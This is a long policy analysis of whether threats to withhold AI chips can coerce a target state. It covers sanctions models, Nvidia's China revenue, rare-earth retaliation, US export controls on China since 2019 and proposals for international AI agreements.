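A government that forbids its own firms to trade with a target also has to decide how strictly to enforce the ban. In *When Are Sanctions Effective?*, Bapat and Kwon (2015) built a model around this decision. The sender chooses whether to impose sanctions and how strictly to enforce them. Its firms choose whether to obey or look for ways around the law, knowing that foreign rivals may take any customers they give up. The target decides whether to concede, based on how much trade it expects to lose.

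Bapat and Kwon conclude that sanctions work best when the sender's firms have a moderate share of the target's market. If the share is small, the sender loses little by enforcing the sanction, but the sanction does little harm to the target. If the share is large, strict enforcement would hurt the target badly, but the sender's firms could permanently lose a valuable market to rivals, so the sender is tempted to enforce the sanction loosely.

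A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Let m be the share of the target's market that the sender's firms hold. A fully enforced sanction costs the target Hm and the sender Lm. The target values its policy at V, and the sender values a concession at S. The target yields only if Hm is greater than V, and the sender enforces only if Lm is less than S. The sanction therefore works only when

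V/H < m < S/L.

If V is 4, H is 20, S is 6 and L is 10, the share has to be between 20 and 60 per cent. If the target cares much more about its policy, so that V is 14, the lower limit rises to 70 per cent, and no share works because the lower limit is now above the upper one. L depends on whether rivals can take over the business. If they can't, most customers will come back after the dispute, and L will be smaller. If L is 5, there is no upper limit, because even a sender with the whole market would be willing to enforce.

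Bapat and Kwon tested their prediction on the TIES data and found support for it. The result may help explain why other researchers found no clear relationship between the target's overall trade with the sender and the success of threats. If success rises and then falls as the share grows, a regression that fits a straight line could easily miss the pattern. But the test doesn't show what a moderate share would be in the market for one product, such as AI chips.

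A simple reading of the model implies that the United States would enforce sanctions on AI chips poorly, because American firms design most of the world's supply. Whether this is right depends on how much of the lost business a rival such as Huawei could take, and how much of that American firms could win back later.

### The revenue at stake

China is the best case for measuring the cost because it is a large customer and the United States has already restricted its purchases. A cutoff aimed at almost any other country would cost suppliers less. The figures below come from the *Segment Information* table in Nvidia's annual accounts and from its quarterly report for early 2026.

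| Period | Revenue from customers based in China | Total revenue | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2024 | $12.3 billion | $60.9 billion | 20% |
| Year to January 2025 | $25.0 billion | $130.5 billion | 19% |
| Year to January 2026 | $19.7 billion | $215.9 billion | 9% |
| Quarter to April 2026 | $4.6 billion | $81.6 billion | 6% |

These figures are based on where the customer has its headquarters, so they include chips that Chinese companies bought for use abroad. They also include products other than AI chips. Hopper is the generation of data-centre chips that the United States has allowed Nvidia to sell to China in limited versions. Nvidia shipped no Hopper chips to China in the last of these quarters, down from $4.6 billion in the same quarter a year earlier.

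Nvidia's sales growth elsewhere far exceeded the sales it lost in China. Between the quarters ending in April 2025 and April 2026, its revenue from Chinese customers fell by $5.1 billion while its total revenue rose by $37.6 billion. According to Nvidia, its revenue then grew by another $19.6 billion between the July and October quarters of 2026, about as much as it had earned from Chinese customers in the whole previous financial year.

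The cost is low partly because other customers are buying so much. When chips are scarce, a supplier barred from selling to one country can sell the same chips elsewhere. This could change quickly if demand from other buyers fell. Losing a large customer would then cost Nvidia far more, because it would still have to pay its own suppliers. Its supply commitments have risen from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). A threat to withhold chips may therefore be most credible during a boom.

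The other suppliers have different amounts to lose:

- ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, earned about a third of its 2025 system sales in China and expected about a fifth in 2026.
- Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest maker of chipmaking equipment, earned around 40 per cent of its revenue there in the year to March 2025.
- TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, gets only about a tenth of its revenue from Chinese customers.
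- SK Hynix, the South Korean memory maker, made about a quarter of its sales in China in 2024. It and Samsung also own large memory plants there, which a dispute could put at risk.

Most of this revenue does not come from AI chips. ASML has never sold its most advanced machines to China, and Tokyo Electron's customers there mostly make older kinds of chip. A cutoff limited to finished AI processors would not affect these sales unless China targeted them in retaliation. Stopping a country from building its own chip industry would directly threaten them.

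### Write-downs and research budgets

A sudden cutoff can also leave suppliers with goods they can't sell. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China within the limits of earlier controls. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments, in a quarter when its net income was $18.8 billion (Nvidia, 2025). AMD took a charge of about $800 million over its own chip for the Chinese market.

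At first, Nvidia sold little of its H20 stock to other buyers. Nvidia (2025) later reported that selling about $650 million of H20s outside China let it reverse $180 million of the charge, or 4 per cent. The charge is a one-time cost, and the sender's firms can avoid much of it if they know the rules beforehand. A standing threat would give chip designers a reason not to build up stocks that only one country will buy.

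In the longer term, lost sales could reduce chip firms' research. *Decoupling Risks* (2025) estimated that if all American chip sales to China ended, US chip firms would lose about $77 billion in the first year and cut research spending by about $14 billion, or 24 per cent. The report was published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank with funding from technology companies.

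That comes to 18 cents of research for each dollar of lost sales, which is probably too high an estimate for AI chips. Nvidia spends about 8 cents of each dollar of revenue on research, so by the same reasoning its $5.1 billion drop in quarterly Chinese revenue would have cut quarterly research spending by about $0.4 billion. But that spending rose by $2.3 billion over the year. It might have risen more with Chinese sales, but Nvidia does not seem to have been short of money for research. The 18-cent estimate is more plausible for firms that make equipment or ordinary chips, because they rely more on China and have grown much more slowly.

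*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), by Crosignani and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls lost about $130 billion in stock market value, and that their profits and employment fell. The suppliers also dropped Chinese customers that the controls didn't cover, and the study found no sign that they replaced the lost business at home or in friendly countries. The typical supplier has therefore fared worse than Nvidia.

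### Retaliation and rare earths

The target can raise the sender's costs by cutting off something in return. In December 2024, a day after a new round of American chip controls, China generally prohibited exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in making semiconductors and weapons. The target can also punish firms for obeying the sender. According to Game Industry Library's summary of an Nvidia annual report, Chinese antitrust regulators preliminarily found that Nvidia broke the terms of an earlier takeover by complying with US controls.

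China's strongest tool is its hold on rare earths, a group of 17 metals. Small amounts of them go into the powerful magnets in electric vehicles, wind turbines and missiles. China refines more than 90 per cent of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

In early April 2025 President Trump sharply raised tariffs on Chinese goods. China responded with tariffs of its own and began to require a licence for each export of seven rare earths, including two needed for the best magnets. That month it also barred exports of dual-use goods, those with both civilian and military uses, to 16 American entities, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The rare-earth licences came slowly, and in May Ford shut a Chicago car plant for a week because it had run short of magnets.

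The two governments agreed to a truce in Geneva that month, but the United States complained that China was still not issuing the licences and stopped sales of chip-design software to China. After further talks in London in June, China promised to speed up the licences and the United States allowed the software sales again. The United States was therefore already trading technology controls for minerals.

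On 30 September the US Commerce Department published the affiliates rule, which extended the restrictions on listed companies to any firm at least half owned by them. Until then, the restrictions did not automatically apply to subsidiaries, so a listed company could often buy through one. The rule closed this loophole but also restricted thousands more firms at once.

China replied on 9 October by adding five more rare earths to its control list, along with processing technology, some battery materials and industrial diamonds. It also claimed control over goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, much as the American foreign direct product rule does for chips. China would review case by case any applications to use the metals in making advanced chips. Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff from 1 November.

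After Trump and President Xi met in South Korea on 30 October, the United States suspended its affiliates rule for a year and China did the same with its October measures. China's April licensing system stayed in force, according to Global Rift, as did the main American controls on AI chips.

The truce has since survived only through short extensions. On 9 November 2026 China extended its pause by two months, to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) keeps the affiliates rule on hold until the same day. According to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), China held another summit later in November and then extended a separate pause in its ban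 on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to 27 January, but it still bans sales to American military users.

### Did China's threat work?

In this episode China was the sender and the United States the target. China had already imposed the April licences. It had scheduled most of the October measures to start in November or December, so they were still a threat when the two sides settled. Washington suspended the affiliates rule within six weeks of publishing it, which looks like a success at the threat stage.

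The April licences probably made the October threat more believable, because American manufacturers had already run short of magnets. This fits Peterson's finding that a sender's recent behaviour affects how the next target responds, except that here the target was the same both times.

But China also gave up its October measures, which it had announced only after the affiliates rule, and the wider deal covered tariffs and farm purchases. TIES coders would probably record a negotiated settlement. Washington may also have had its own reasons to drop the rule. For example, Applied Materials, an American equipment maker, expected the rule to reduce its revenue by about $600 million in its 2026 financial year.

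China's leverage also had limits. The truce left existing American chip controls in place and has not stopped every new one. On 15 November 2026, six days after both sides extended their pauses, the US government issued a rule on Chinese access to advanced chips through data centres in other countries, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Nine days later, China extended its pause on the gallium ban anyway.

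China loses little revenue by withholding rare earths. Its exports of the metals and their magnets are worth only a few billion dollars a year, less than Nvidia alone earned from Chinese customers in the first quarter of its 2026 financial year. The target loses much more than China does, because a missing magnet can hold up production of a whole car. This advantage may not last, since the threat has pushed the United States to pay for its own supply. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to invest in MP Materials, an American rare-earth producer, and guaranteed it a minimum price.

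Chip firms' revenue is therefore a poor guide to the sender cost of a threat to withhold AI chips. Losing a few per cent of Nvidia's sales might look affordable, but Chinese retaliation would also leave the supplying country with idle car plants and delayed weapons. Few other countries could retaliate on this scale.

### Does selling chips preserve leverage?

A country can only threaten to withhold something that the target still buys from it. This point has become part of a wider argument over whether selling AI chips to China keeps it dependent on American technology or helps it catch up.

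In May 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that the company's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from 95 per cent to 50 per cent in four years. He called the export controls a failure because they had given Chinese rivals both customers and a reason to improve. Developers who write programs for Nvidia's chips use its CUDA software, so switching to another maker's chips takes time and money. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, argued in July 2025 that America should sell China enough chips for its developers to get hooked on American technology.

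Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, disagreed in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), arguing that access to very large numbers of chips would decide whether Chinese companies could match the leading American models. One piece of evidence is that Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than money.

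Chris McGuire, a former US official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, disputes Huang's claim that Chinese chipmakers will soon fill the gap. In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), he projected that Huawei's total output of AI computing power would shrink relative to Nvidia's, from about 5 per cent in 2025 to about 2 per cent in 2027. If he is right, the controls have helped Huawei win customers but have not enabled it to meet their needs.

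Both Huang and Amodei have a commercial interest in their positions, since Nvidia sells chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers. They also cite evidence about different questions. Nvidia's falling market share shows that it lost sales, but some of those sales would have gone to Chinese firms anyway, because Beijing has subsidised a domestic chip industry since well before the controls. DeepSeek's shortage of chips shows that the controls hurt, but not how long the effect will last.

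The history of ZTE gives Huang some support, because the company regained access to American chips in 2018 and still depended on them seven years later. But ZTE was a company choosing its suppliers, whereas a government can decide to do without the better product. Nvidia reported for the quarter to April 2026 that it had licences to ship small amounts of the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20, but had earned nothing from them and did not know whether China would let the chips in. According to Jon Peddie Research, Hopper shipments to China remained under 1 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the following quarter, which means less than $890 million.

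If Beijing limits purchases to protect its own chipmakers, offering to sell more chips will not keep China dependent, because the supplying countries don't control how much it buys. Such limits also suggest that China's government, at least, thinks dependence is a serious danger.

Past chip sales would both strengthen and weaken a threat to cut off supply under an AI agreement. A country that buys many American chips each year has more to lose from a cutoff, and its developers would find it harder to switch to other chips. But it also has more chips in its data centres, which it can keep using. A country that has already lost nearly all its supply has little left to lose from a further cutoff. In the simplified model, American firms' share of China's market may now be below the lower limit, where the sanction costs little to enforce but takes too little away. Only an offer to resume sales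 would restore the leverage.

### Suppliers with unequal costs

If a cutoff covered equipment and memory as well as finished chips, the United States would probably impose it with partners. Some partners would lose more than others, and the one with the most to lose may be the first to seek an exception.

How much this matters depends on whether the partners sell substitutes. Suppose three countries have a 90, 80 and 50 per cent chance of carrying out a joint threat, and decide independently. If the target could buy what it needs from any one of them, all three must carry out the threat to cut it off, and the chance of that is 36 per cent. If each controls a different stage of production that the target cannot do without, only one needs to carry out the threat, and the chance is 99 per cent.

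The AI chip supply chain has both sole suppliers and competing ones. The target can't replace ASML's most advanced machines with anyone else's, so the Dutch government could block those sales by itself. American, Japanese and European firms compete to sell many other kinds of chipmaking equipment, so when one country restricts its firms, firms elsewhere can take the sales. China's share of ASML's system sales rose from about 14 per cent in 2022 to about 41 per cent in 2024, after the United States had restricted its own equipment makers. Much of the rise came from stockpiling machines that American firms don't make, but it did little to persuade those firms that the burden was evenly shared.

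Retaliation can make the costs more unequal, because the target chooses whom to hurt. In September 2024 Bloomberg reported that Toyota had warned Japanese officials that China might cut off minerals for car production if Japan tightened its controls on chip equipment. A year later the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, and China blocked exports from the company's Chinese plant. European carmakers soon ran short of simple chips, and the Dutch suspended their order in November. Carmakers were the likely victims in both cases, although they had nothing to gain from the controls.

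A target that sees these differences has less reason to believe a joint threat. It can offer the most exposed partner a separate deal, or wait for that partner's industries to complain. If that partner leaves the coalition, withholding costs the other members more, because the sales they give up may go to the former partner.

One remedy is compensation. If a cutoff would cost a partner 6 and it values the result at 4, it will stay out unless the others make up at least 2. The others will be willing to pay if its participation is worth more than that to them. Lisa Martin describes something similar in the Falklands War of 1982. Britain needed the European Community to keep sanctions on Argentina, and Martin argues that linking the sanctions to a dispute over the Community's budget helped hold most members together. Italy and Ireland still dropped out after about a month.

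A promise of compensation has its own credibility problem, because the partner bears its losses first and the others may then refuse to pay. Setting money aside beforehand would help, as the escrow account did in the ZTE settlement. The money could come from a levy on chip sales. The United States already applies a 25 per cent tariff to H200s that pass through the country for inspection on their way to China. If a coalition collected the same rate on all licensed sales, four years of steady trade would build a fund equal to one year's revenue. But a government that earns money from the sales has another reason not to stop them.

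Members could also share licensing decisions. In the Cold War committee CoCom, any member could veto another's request for an exception, which made it harder for one country's firms to take business that another country's firms had given up. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced CoCom in 1996, has no such veto, so each government makes its own decisions.

Shared licensing would protect coalition members from one another but not from a producer outside the group, such as Huawei. It could also make relief harder to promise, because if every member had to approve new licences, one government could keep the cutoff in place after the target had complied. The members could avoid this by requiring unanimity only for exceptions during a cutoff and agreeing in advance that normal licensing resumes once inspectors confirm compliance.

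## US chip controls on China since 2019

Since 2019 the United States has increasingly restricted China's access to advanced chips, with several reversals. Most of these controls are meant to deny China the chips and have no stated conditions for lifting them, so we can't tell from them whether a threat to withhold chips would change China's policy. They are better evidence on how a target adapts, because China has had seven years to find ways around them. The reversals also give some idea of how long a target might expect a cutoff to last.

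### Huawei, 2019 and 2020

In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei, China's largest maker of telecoms equipment, and 68 of its affiliates on the Entity List, citing alleged breaches of American sanctions on Iran. The department said it would refuse export licences by default, and the listing set no conditions for removal. But within days President Trump suggested that Huawei could be part of a trade deal, and after meeting President Xi in Osaka that June he said American firms could go on selling to the company. Temporary licences allowed some trade to continue until August 2020.

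The listing also had a large gap, because it mostly didn't cover the processors that Huawei designed and TSMC made in Taiwan. In May 2020 the department extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that Huawei designed and foundries made with American tools, but allowed 120 days for orders already in production. That August it widened the rule to cover chips that other companies designed, if Huawei was the buyer. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in mid-September.

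Huawei had prepared for this by building up its stocks of chips, components and materials, which according to Nikkei grew by 73 per cent in 2019, to about $23 billion. Its revenue still fell by 29 per cent in 2021, partly because it had sold its cheaper phone brand, but had almost returned to its 2020 level by 2024. In August 2023 Huawei launched a phone with a processor that SMIC had made in China on a 7-nanometre process.

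ZTE had shut down within weeks under a ban that covered even the parts in its warehouses. Huawei had its own chip designers, and it could use its stockpile and work with a domestic foundry. It still took about three years to replace the processors it had lost, and the replacements were 7-nanometre chips, which TSMC had been mass-producing since 2018.

### The rules of October 2022 and October 2023

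In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell the best AI chips, and the machines for making advanced chips, to any buyer in China. A few weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, an aim that no change in Chinese policy would have met.

The rule covered an AI chip only if it met two thresholds. The chip had to score at least 4,800 for processing power, and it had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The department calculates the processing score by multiplying the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's A100 just met both thresholds, with a score of 4,992 and a transfer rate of 600. Nvidia cut the transfer rate to 400 and sold the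 result in China as the A800. It modified its newer H100 in much the same way to make the H800. The Chinese developer DeepSeek later reported training one of its best-known models on 2,048 H800s.

A year later the department dropped the transfer-rate test, which brought both chips under control, and added a test of processing power per unit of chip area. It also required licences for exports to more than 40 other countries through which buyers might reroute chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores only 2,368 for processing power but has more and faster memory than the H100. That makes it useful for running AI models but much less useful for training them.

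The leading US chip firm thus did part of China's adapting to the controls. This was legal, and it happened because the controls set a fixed threshold and chip sellers can redesign their products within months. In December 2024 the Commerce Department closed another gap by restricting high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese AI chips also need.

### The H20 ban and its reversal

In April 2025, during the tariff dispute, the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 as well. The administration had given no public warning and made no demand of China. Fourteen weeks later, on 14 July, Nvidia said that officials had promised to grant the licences.

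The US government said it got two things in return. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the control a "negotiating chip" in that year's trade talks, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked its reversal to the deal over rare-earth magnets. In August, Nvidia and AMD also agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from the licensed sales.

Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025, 15 per cent of which would have been $7.5 million. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered at least $16 billion of them in the first three months of the year, but China's internet regulator then summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip, and officials discouraged companies from buying it.

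### The H200 decision

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which is nearly seven times as powerful as the H20 by the department's measure. In January 2026 the department replaced its effective presumption of refusal with a review of each application. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), applicants had to show that the exports would not reduce supply to American customers, that the Chinese buyers had compliance and screening procedures, and that the chips had been independently tested in the United States.

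The United States also imposed a 25 per cent tariff on chips that pass through the country on their way from Taiwan to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The government probably collects the money as an import tariff because the US constitution forbids taxes on exports.

Companies applied to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and the department approved more than 879,000, or about a quarter, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the US military lists as Chinese military companies. But EconoTimes points out that the records, dated 11 May 2026, mark the approved sales as not yet shipped.

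Few chips reached China at first. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By then the obstacle was the Chinese government, which had begun to require its own import licences. The first deliveries under those licences came in August, and companies had to keep most of their American-approved allowance outside the mainland (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

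Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were sitting in Hong Kong by early November because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026). Several big internet companies had each obtained about 10,000.

The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products, the family that includes the H200, to China in the quarter ending 25 October. Reuters had reported a price of about $27,000 a chip at the start of the year. At that price, Nvidia's sales amount to roughly 90,000 chips, and 600,000 would have brought in about $16 billion. Nvidia or its distributors may still have owned most of the chips, or the estimate may be too high.

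On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped these shipments and had no plans to resume them. She gave no reason. The H200 licences were therefore used for only a few months.

### The November 2026 rule

Two days later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced AI chips to any data centre, anywhere, that provides a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. It makes an exception for the systems that online shops and social media use to recommend products and posts. Earlier American controls had mostly restricted where chips could be sent, so a Chinese company that could not import them could often rent time on them in a data centre in another country.

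The threshold is 12 million on the department's scale, summed over all the chips serving such customers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H200s. The 2,048 chips DeepSeek reported using would have totalled nearly three times the threshold. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting a customer's work between them.

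The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the receiving company is headquartered in the United States. The department sees a high risk of diversion in these countries. The rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in its last days and that no one enforced.

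The new rule is closer to denial than to coercion in its treatment of China, since its stated purpose is to "undermine the ability" of Chinese companies to train advanced models, and it includes no demands on Beijing. China's foreign ministry nevertheless called it "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The rule does contain threats against others. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Countries that "tolerate evasion" may face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the American export system.

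The threat to the data centres has a clear demand and a deadline, but the threat to countries has neither. The department does not say what counts as tolerating evasion and promises only to "consider" the consequences. Morgan and Kobayashi's finding on clear demands suggests that data-centre operators are more likely to comply than governments are.

| Measure | Warning beforehand | How long it has lasted | What Washington relaxed, and for what |
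|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's listing, May 2019 | None | Still in force | Temporary licences until August 2020, during trade talks |
| Foreign direct product rule for Huawei, May 2020 | 120 days for orders in production | Still in force | Licences for some older technology |
| Chip rules, October 2022 and 2023 | Letters to Nvidia in 2022, press reports in 2023 | Still in force for the best chips | The H200 and similar chips from January 2026, with a 25 per cent tariff |
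| H20 licence requirement, April 2025 | None in public | 14 weeks until Washington promised licences | The H20, for 15 per cent of revenue and, officials said, rare earths |
| Data-centre rule, November 2026 | 90 days for existing data centres | Since 19 November 2026 | Nothing so far |

### Stockpiles and smuggling

Chinese buyers have usually stocked up when they expected a new control, as Huawei did in 2019 and 2020. In August 2023, two months before the second chip rule, the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, mostly A800s. The H20 orders of early 2025 were even larger. Afesorgbor found the same pattern in trade generally. A stockpile of data-centre chips lasts longer than Huawei's stockpile of phone processors did, because a data centre keeps using the same chips, while Huawei used up processors with every phone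 it made.

Smuggling is harder to measure. The Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. If the median is right, more restricted chips were smuggled in that year than Nvidia sold under licence in the quarter to October 2026. But the range is so wide that smuggling could have been either a minor source of supply or a main one.

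Individual cases give firmer numbers on smuggling, but only a minimum. The Financial Times found that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips reached China in the three months after the H20 ban. On 8 December 2025, the same day Trump announced the H200 decision, the Justice Department disclosed a case in which a network had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, which would be about 6,000 chips at $27,000 each. The House Foreign Affairs Committee says that Nvidia named possible smuggling fronts as intermediaries in some of its own licence applications.

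Prices show that these routes do not meet demand. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year before. A server with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which remain under American controls, cost more than 20 million yuan, AsiaOne reports. If smugglers could bring in as many chips as they liked, competition should have kept prices much closer to those abroad.

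Renting chips abroad may have mattered more than smuggling for the largest training runs. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese AI model shows signs of training on banned Blackwell chips. The export lawyer Dan Fisher-Owens told the outlet that some of this training may have happened in data centres outside China. If so, the controls before November 2026 did much more to keep China from owning the chips than from using them. This is a reason not to treat the progress of Chinese AI as proof that a cutoff can't work, because the best-funded developers were never completely cut off.

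### Chinese chips

The controls gave Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. A few months later, Bloomberg implied a higher figure for 2025, reporting that output of Huawei's main AI chip, the 910C, was due to roughly double to about 600,000 in 2026.

The 910C has about four fifths of the H200's speed on paper, so a year of that planned output would have less raw computing power than the 600,000 H200s said to be in Hong Kong. The 910C is also harder to use. In 2025 DeepSeek reportedly tried to train a new model on Huawei chips, ran into persistent technical problems and went back to Nvidia chips for the training. In November 2026 Reuters still described the H200, which is two generations old, as having capabilities that Chinese alternatives had yet to match.

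Huawei's actual output may differ from its plans, and other Chinese firms such as Cambricon also make AI chips, so total domestic supply could be well above or below what these figures suggest. The figures fit McGuire's projection that Huawei's output would grow but shrink relative to Nvidia's. In van Bergeijk and van Marrewijk's terms, the permanent damage seems to be large for AI chips. That favours a sender, provided the target's government cares enough about the damage to change its policy.

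### When the target refuses the chips

In July 2026, The Information reported that Chinese officials might approve imports of fewer than 200,000 Nvidia H200 chips in total, only for training AI models, and wanted companies to run their models on Chinese processors. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware.

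China's government is turning away most of the chips it could buy, which shows that it values independence more than those chips, at least for now. This seriously weakens any threat to withhold chips from China, because the government is already choosing to go without most of them. Stronger American enforcement would not solve this problem.

A cutoff would still do China some harm. Beijing can end the shortage whenever it likes by letting the Hong Kong chips in. An American cutoff would take that choice away, though only after any stockpile had aged. Chinese companies also still want Nvidia's products. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker chip that the American rules allow, with a combined list price above $35 billion. If Nvidia delivers them and Beijing lets them in, China will have much more to lose from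 a cutoff than the H200 figures suggest.

High prices on the unofficial market also hurt developers, while the import limits help Huawei and its suppliers, which the government wants to support. A threat aimed at the developers would work only if they could persuade the government to act on their behalf, and they have not yet persuaded it to release the H200s.

### Have the reversals weakened later threats?

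Peterson's finding about recent retreats may not show that the H20 and H200 decisions made later chip threats less believable, because it comes from cases where Washington threatened a sanction and then failed to impose it. With chips, Washington has usually imposed the control, often without any warning, and relaxed it afterwards. A target looking at this record has little reason to doubt that Washington would start a cutoff, but more reason to doubt that the cutoff would last.

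That doubt can be enough to make a threat fail. Suppose a target would lose 2 units a month from a cutoff and values the disputed policy at 12. If it expects the cutoff to last a year, it should yield, since it would lose 24 by holding out. If it expects the cutoff to last a little over three months, as the H20 ban did, it would lose between 6 and 7, so it should hold out even if it is certain that the sender will carry out the threat.

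Despite these reversals, some controls have lasted. Huawei has been on the Entity List for more than seven years, and the ban on Nvidia's newest chips has outlasted a change of president. Washington relaxed controls on a weak chip and then on an ageing one. A careful target would conclude that the United States relaxes controls on products it has only slight objections to selling. That is weaker evidence of how Washington would respond to a breach it considered dangerous.

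The target would also notice that American officials disagree. Kessler pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. When his bureau published the November rule, it took the unusual step of saying in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. Whether the US reverses a control, or later restores it, may depend on which officials have influence with the president that month, which a foreign government can't easily predict.

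### What flexible controls have bought

Defenders of flexibility can reply that a control is useless for bargaining if no one will ever lift it. This is true but not a complete defense, and the reversals at least show that Washington can restore supply.

The United States has received little in return for easing its controls. The clearest exchange, over rare earths in the summer of 2025, mostly undid measures that the two governments had introduced that spring. The H200 decision brought in at most about $600 million in the quarter to October 2026, if the full 25 per cent applied to all $2.4 billion of sales. Neither government announced any Chinese concession in exchange. Beijing then blocked most of the chips, so it probably would not have conceded much to get them.

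The United States restricted the H20 and H200 because of what Chinese companies and the Chinese military might do with them, and it relaxed the restrictions even though those possible uses had not changed. Even ZTE had to accept harsher terms before it got its suppliers back. The H20 and H200 decisions show that relief is possible, but they give a target no reason to think that complying would bring it. A target would see lobbying and leverage in other disputes as better ways to get relief.

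Bargaining over chip controls has also made them harder to tighten. China's commerce ministry said that the November 2026 rule departed from the consensus between Trump and Xi, and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The warning came days before another meeting between the two presidents (Stanciuc, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, 2026). Once chip supply is part of a general truce, the other side can treat any new control as a breach, even one that responds to its own evasion of existing controls.

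## Threatening to withhold chips from a state that breaks an AI agreement

Washington has not said what China would have to do to regain free access to the best AI chips. An agreement backed by chip supply would have to specify this, because the threat would be tied to particular limits on AI. No such agreement exists. The closest thing to one is a channel on AI safety that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Several researchers have proposed agreements that go much further, though they disagree about what a chip threat should achieve.

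### What the proposals say

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) proposes an early version of this threat. The United States and its democratic allies would lead a group whose members regulate their most advanced AI developers, share the benefits of AI, and keep dangerous systems from non-members. As with nuclear safeguards, a central organisation and the other members would both check that each member enforces the agreed safety standards at home. A member that fails to do so would risk expulsion, which would cut it off from advanced chips and software. O'Keefe does not say who would decide on an expulsion, and he leaves open whether a country like China could join.

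The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, has a much more detailed plan. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles. The draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (the basic steps of computer arithmetic), about a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Smaller runs above 10²² operations need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s must be in a declared facility. The draft also restricts some research. It treats unauthorised development above the limits as aimed at superintelligence, whatever the violator's motives.

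An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, runs the agreement. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which range from hacking to military strikes. A single state can also take Protective Actions as a last resort if it has credible evidence.

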